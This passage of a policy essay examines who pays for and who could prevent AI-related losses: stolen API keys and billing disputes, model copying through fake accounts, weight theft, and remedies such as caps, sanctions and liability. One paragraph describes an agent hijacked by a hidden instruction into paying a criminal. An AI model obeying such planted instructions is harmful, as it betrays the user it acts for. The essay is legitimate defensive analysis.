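The reply is therefore convincing for difficult attacks with small profits, and for trade in stolen access, where the model itself is the product. It is weak for ordinary fraud, which a mediocre model can do well. Rescorla's advice is better there, because a bank that delays a suspicious payment protects its customer whichever model wrote the message.

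## Who bears the losses, and who has reason to prevent them?

A bank has reason to delay a suspicious payment, since it may otherwise have to refund the customer. AI companies often have less to lose. When a thief uses a stolen API key, the provider sees the spending jump first, but it normally bills the key's owner.

An externality is a cost that falls on someone other than the person making the decision. Suppose a provider could save its customers $5 million by spending $1 million a year on stopping unusual charges. Together they would be $4 million better off. But if the customers bear the whole loss, the provider would be spending $1 million to save other people's money, and it may decide not to.

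| Attack | Who usually pays | Who could most easily prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| Stolen API key | The key's owner, unless the provider cancels the bill | The owner, by protecting the key, and the provider, by stopping sudden spending |
| False accounts and shared subscriptions | The provider | The provider |
| Fraud or extortion with a model's help | The victim, or the victim's bank or insurer | Banks and software makers, because the criminal can switch models |
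| Hijacked agent | The agent's user | The agent's developer |
| Manipulated answers | The buyer, and honest sellers who lose the sale | The company running the assistant, and websites that host fake reviews |
| Copying through the API | The model's developer, and the public if the copy lacks safeguards | The developer, and cloud companies that sell access to the model |
| Stolen weights | The developer, and the public if the thief uses the model to do harm | The developer and its contractors |

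Providers have the strongest reason to act against fake accounts, because they lose their own money to them. They have less reason to protect weights from a foreign state, since much of the harm would fall on people who have never been their customers.

The owner of a stolen key does not always pay for its use. METR, the non-profit that lost about $600,000 through one key, tests AI models. Woollacott (2026), in *Hackers ran up a $600,000 AI bill after swiping API keys*, reports that the model's developer had given METR the credits for free. A METR researcher had put the key in a program whose login check failed without warning, which left it open to the internet for several days. METR could have prevented the theft, but the developer supplied the stolen computing. The developer's own cost was probably well below the $600,000 it would have charged a customer.

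### An $82,000 bill

In February 2026, a thief used a Google Cloud key stolen from three developers in Mexico to run Gemini models for about two days. Their firm normally spent $180 a month on AI services, but the theft left it with a bill of $82,314, according to TechSpot's *A stolen Gemini API key turned a $180 bill into $82,000*. One of the developers wrote on Reddit that the charges would bankrupt the company (Tom's Hardware's *Gemini API key thief racks up $82,314 in charges*).

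The same month, the security firm Truffle Security showed how easily a thief could get such a key. For over a decade, Google had told developers that the keys for services such as Google Maps were not secret, so website owners pasted them into pages where any visitor could read them. Leon explains in *Google API Keys Weren't Secrets. But then Gemini Changed the Rules* that if someone later switched on Gemini in the same project, the old key could also give access to Gemini. Google did not warn the owner. A stranger who copied the key could run up charges and read files the owner had stored with Gemini.

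Leon's team searched a November 2025 archive of the web and found 2,863 working keys with this problem. Their owners included banks, security companies and Google itself. When the team reported the flaw, Google first replied that the system was working as intended. A week later, Google accepted that it was a bug, after the team showed that a key on one of Google's own product pages gave access to Gemini.

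This is a clear externality, because Google decided what the old keys could do and the website owners got the bills. The owners could have restricted their keys, but few would think to re-examine a key that Google had told them they could publish. Truffle Security's *Google Fixes the Gemini API Key Privilege Escalation Issue* (2026) lists the Mexican bill among the consequences of the flaw, though the thief may have obtained that key in another way.

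### How billing disputes end

Google had not offered the Mexican firm a reduction when TechSpot reported on the case, and no later outcome seems to be public. Other disputes give some idea of what a victim can expect.

A customer named Danan watched $5,000 of charges appear in about five minutes while he was looking for their source. The charges to his card totaled $10,138, mostly for video and image generation, which he had never used. He said he had spending caps in place and had followed Google's advice in publishing the API key. Google told him it had found no evidence of fraud and refused a refund, according to The Register's *Google users fight for refunds as unauthorized API usage bills soar*.

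Another company got a better outcome, but slowly. It wrote on Google's developer forum that attackers had run up about $19,000 in charges through a Maps key it had created in 2018 and never used in a finished product (*Stuck for 60 days with $19,000 bill due to Gemini privilege escalation*). While the dispute was open, Google collected the money from the reseller that sold the company its cloud services, and the reseller told the company to repay it in instalments. Google approved an adjustment of $19,522 in late August but had still not processed the payment by 10 September, nearly three months after the theft.

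Customers can also ask their bank to reverse the charge, and one person in the same forum discussion recovered part of £8,500 this way. But this can be risky for anyone who depends on other Google services. PPC Land's *Google finally adds Gemini API spend caps after billing chaos hit devs* (2026) describes a developer who disputed charges caused by a Google billing error in 2025. Google disabled his payment profile, which also stopped him from paying for apps and YouTube.

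These are mostly the victims' own accounts, and people whose bills Google cancelled promptly have little reason to post complaints. The accounts are good evidence that refunds can be slow and uncertain, but they don't show how often Google refuses them.

### Whether the default limits changed

In March 2026, Google introduced monthly spending caps that customers can set for each project, and a maximum for each billing account. According to PPC Land, OpenAI and Anthropic already let customers set limits.

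The account maximum starts at $250 a month, according to Google's *Billing* page. It rises automatically to $2,000 once the customer has paid $100 and three days have passed since the first payment, then to between $20,000 and $100,000 or more after $1,000 in payments and 30 days. A firm that spends $180 a month would qualify for the highest tier after six months, with a limit at least 111 times its normal spending. The new maximum might have saved the Mexican developers most of their $82,000, but could still have left them with a ruinous bill.

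A family tyre shop in Brazil had a similar experience three months after Google announced the caps. It normally paid about $44 a month. On 10 June, Google charged the shop's card $7,500 within an hour, with another $6,500 pending, according to the owner's post, *Unrestricted API key + AI Studio silently enabled Gemini* (2026).

A cap that the customer sets can be much lower, but it takes about ten minutes to work, and the customer pays for anything spent in the meantime. Ten minutes would cost $1,250 at the rate the tyre shop was losing money, and $10,000 at Danan's rate.

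Prepayment offers better protection. Google now makes it the default for new Gemini customers, who buy credit in advance and lose service when it runs out. This limits a thief to spending roughly what is in the account, unless the customer has turned on automatic top-ups without a monthly limit.

Google has also dealt with the old Maps keys. Gemini began rejecting unrestricted keys on 19 June, nine days too late to help the tyre shop, and Google planned to stop accepting any keys of the old type by September. Truffle Security considers this a fix for the main flaw, but it won't help someone whose new key is stolen from a laptop.

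### What a provider gains by doing nothing

A provider can make money from a theft. If supplying $1 of model use costs the provider 40 cents, it makes about $49,000 by collecting the Mexican firm's $82,000 bill and loses about $33,000 by canceling it. The provider may never collect from a firm that goes bankrupt, and it may lose a customer who would have paid for years. But those losses are small when the customer normally spends $180 a month.

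Developers have a stronger reason to prevent copying of their models, because a copy may compete with their own product. But refusing copiers costs money now, for a benefit that is uncertain and comes later. When Anthropic described its new defences in October 2026, it acknowledged that they had cost it "meaningful revenue". 许 reports that the company had turned away trillions of tokens of paid use and observed that doing nothing is easier when defences are expensive and copiers are paying customers.

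At $2 to $10 per million tokens, a trillion tokens would be worth $2 million to $10 million. Anthropic has an interest in making its sacrifice look large, since it wants other companies to adopt similar defences. Its description of the incentives is still convincing, and probably applies even more to cloud companies that sell access to other developers' models. These companies earn money from a copier's requests and may later earn more by hosting the finished copy.

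Providers do, however, have a reason to prevent losses that could damage their reputation. Google added its spending caps after months of public complaints, and it took the key flaw seriously once its own websites were among the examples. Customers can also switch to a provider with better limits, though competition has not produced steady improvement. Torii's *Google shipped hard monthly spend caps for AI agents* (2026), a software vendor's blog post, reports that OpenAI removed its hard spending caps earlier in 2026 and restored them in July.

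A company that spends millions can negotiate its own limits and refund terms, and its lawyers can credibly threaten to sue. A small team, such as three developers in Mexico, can do neither, and suing over a $10,000 bill rarely makes sense. As a result, the customers least able to bear a loss also put the least pressure on the provider.

### Laws against copying

Most recent American proposals deal with foreign companies that copy models. Existing law covers some of what these companies do. Opening thousands of false accounts to get around a provider's controls probably violates the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking. But Maldonado points out in *The United States Needs a Strategic Response to Adversarial AI Distillation* that prosecutors often can't enforce that law against people abroad, especially in China. A developer could instead sue for theft of trade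 secrets, but it would have trouble winning, because a model's answers are not secret and it is hard to prove that particular answers gave a rival's model its abilities.

The White House promised in an April 2026 memorandum, NSTM-4, to share information about copying campaigns with AI companies, work with them on defences, and "explore a range of measures" against those responsible. IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks* (2026), a think-tank policy memo, criticises NSTM-4 for not naming any specific penalty or enforcement plan.

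The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act would go further. It would give the government 180 days to identify the foreign companies that copy American models and the networks of false accounts that help them. Officials would publish a list of the copiers and vote on whether to add them to the Entity List, which restricts exports to foreign organisations. The president could also freeze their assets. A House committee approved the bill 43 to 0 in April. It had not become law by mid-November, when Hansen (2026) urged Congress in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* to pass it.

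Congress might add the bill to the annual defence bill, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* (2026). By October, the full House and a Senate committee had each passed a version of the defence bill (Cooper and Burke, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*, 2026).

A separate bill from October would have NIST, the US standards agency, write guidance on distillation attacks (Johnson (2026), in *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*). The guidance might most help smaller providers and cloud companies, which have less experience with attackers copying models than Anthropic or OpenAI. It would have little effect on a company that understands the problem but prefers to keep the revenue.

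Companies also need to know what competition law lets them tell each other. Just Security cites an April report that AI developers were limiting what they shared about copying because they were unsure what the law allowed. In 2014, American regulators issued a statement that ordinary sharing of cybersecurity information should not raise competition concerns. A similar statement about AI would cost very little and not require Congress to act.

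### Would sanctions work?

A company on the Commerce Department's Entity List needs a licence to buy American chips and other controlled goods, and officials normally refuse to grant one. That could hurt an AI developer badly, since training on copied answers still takes a lot of computing power. But the department put Zhipu on the list in January 2025 over its links to the Chinese military, and American agencies still accuse it of copying. Restrictions also have less effect on a company that can rent chips in another country.

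The threat of sanctions has to be credible as well as large. Suppose copying saves a company $50 million, and sanctions would cost it $200 million. If the company thinks there is a 10% chance of sanctions, the expected penalty is $20 million and copying still pays. It would have to think the chance was above 25% to be deterred. According to *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI* (Fedasiuk, 2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions in July and said the government was finding watermarks from American models in many Chinese ones. Publishing that evidence would make the threat more credible and let outsiders check the accusation.

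The Model Theft Act could also punish lawful work. Researchers routinely train small models on the answers of larger ones and test models by sending them thousands of questions. Sun Media's *美國防堵AI模型竊取法案引疑慮 恐阻礙創新* (2026) reports the objection that the act relies too heavily on whether someone broke a provider's terms of service. A company can change those terms whenever it likes, so it could in effect change what the government punishes. Critics also worry that officials could put a company on the public list mainly because an American competitor accused it. They want the government to publish a summary of the evidence for each accusation.

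They propose defining the offence as deliberate account fraud combined with systematic copying. Fedasiuk also argues that the government should impose sanctions for industrial-scale fraud but not for distillation itself. This would protect a university researcher who uses an account in her own name. It would also leave a gap, because a copier could set up a real company in a permitted country, pay its bills and never lie about who it was. The gap seems worth accepting. A provider could notice and ban such a company much more easily than 24,000 false accounts, and a ban on distillation would be almost impossible to enforce, since anyone who receives an answer can save it.

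Sanctions would also affect American businesses. Cloud companies would have to check whether their customers had links to a listed company, and Just Security warns that freezing a Chinese developer's assets would raise difficult questions for American firms that have built products on its open-weight models. Fedasiuk expects that ending the copying would slow Chinese progress but not stop it, so American businesses would take on these burdens in return for a delay of unknown length.

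### Security duties for the largest models

Other rules require developers to protect their own models. Under the EU's AI Act, the developer of a general-purpose model with "systemic risk" must provide adequate cybersecurity for the model and the computers it runs on. The law presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The European Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, or €15 million if that is higher.

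The law doesn't define "adequate". Developers who follow a voluntary code of practice must plan for attacks by insiders and by outsiders who don't work for a state. These groups include most thieves who want money. The code exempts a model that is less capable than one whose weights anyone can already download. This exemption is sensible because few thieves would spend much to steal the weaker model.

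California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, relies more on disclosure. Large developers must publish how they protect the weights of unreleased models, and the state can fine them up to $1 million for a violation. They must also report serious incidents, but a theft of weights counts only if it leads to death or injury, so a developer might not have to report a theft in which the weights were sold to a competitor.

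The White House accord of September 2026 adds outside audits, though its commitments are voluntary. Reuters reported in December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so the companies will choose their auditors before anyone knows exactly what those standards require. The audits could still give outsiders their first independent evidence of how well developers protect their weights, if the auditors examine this and publish enough of their findings.

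None of these measures would have helped the Mexican developers, because they protect the model and not the customer's account.

### Moving the cost to someone who can prevent it

Liability rules for payment cards offer a model for stolen keys. American law limits a cardholder's liability for unauthorised credit-card charges to $50, so banks pay for most card fraud and have good reason to detect it. Anderson's comparison of cash-machine disputes suggests such rules reduce fraud.

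A similar rule for API keys might make the customer pay the first $500 and the provider pay the rest. The provider would then have a strong reason to notice that a firm was spending more than 450 times its usual amount. But the rule would also attract false claims. A customer could sell $50,000 of access through a transfer station at half price, report the key stolen and keep the $25,000. Providers would probably respond with lower limits and stricter identity checks, which would inconvenience honest customers. They could avoid some of these problems by applying the rule only to customers who accept a spending limit based on their normal use.

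Liability would let victims of other attacks claim compensation from the developer. It makes most sense for hijacked agents, because the developer decides what the agent can do without asking. If a hidden instruction makes Maria's agent pay a criminal, her bank may refuse to refund her because she had authorised the agent to make payments. A developer that had to repay her would be quicker to add a warning about new account numbers. It might also stop letting small businesses use the agent for payments, or make the agent ask for confirmation so often that it saved her no time.

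Liability works much less well for ordinary fraud. Someone who receives a fake bank letter usually can't tell whether a model wrote it, let alone which one. Developers could reduce their legal risk by refusing more requests, including innocent ones. Fraudsters could then move to open-weight models, whose developers might be outside the courts' jurisdiction.

Insurers can cover a loss without anyone having to prove fault. A Swedish company that lost more than 200,000 kronor to stolen Gemini keys turned to its insurer after 20 days of trying to settle with Google (*Production project hijacked April 23, 200,000+ SEK fraud, 5 open support cases* (2026)). Insurers can also require precautions, such as a spending cap. If one customer in 1,000 lost $80,000 each year, an insurer could cover the losses by charging each customer $80 a year, plus its own costs.

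Insurers would have trouble setting that price, because providers don't publish how many keys thieves steal or what the victims lose. A flaw at one provider could also produce thousands of claims at once. An insurer with 100,000 customers would expect about $8 million of claims in a normal year. If a flaw like the one in Google's keys hit 2% of those customers, claims would reach $160 million. Insurers could limit what they pay for such an event, but customers would then lose cover when they most needed it.

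Mandatory standards would prevent some losses without relying on victims to bring claims. A regulator could require every provider to offer a hard spending cap and to ask for consent before an old key gains access to an expensive new service. These measures are cheap and would be familiar to consumers of electricity or mobile data. More detailed standards would quickly become outdated, and providers could meet them without improving security. They would also burden a start-up more than Google, which could reduce competition.

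Prosecuting resellers would reduce the demand for stolen keys. Microsoft's lawsuit against Storm-2139 shows that a company can sue a reseller without waiting for the police. A successful case might take a popular service offline and make its customers more wary. But the software for running a transfer station is free, so a competitor can replace the service within days. Many resellers also operate where American courts have no power, and the Chinese government has little reason to help American companies keep Chinese customers out.

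Foreign governments might cooperate more readily against resellers who use stolen keys, since the victims can be anywhere. Resellers may hold keys stolen from a company in Sweden or a tyre shop in Brazil, which would give police there a reason to investigate unrelated to the rivalry between America and China.
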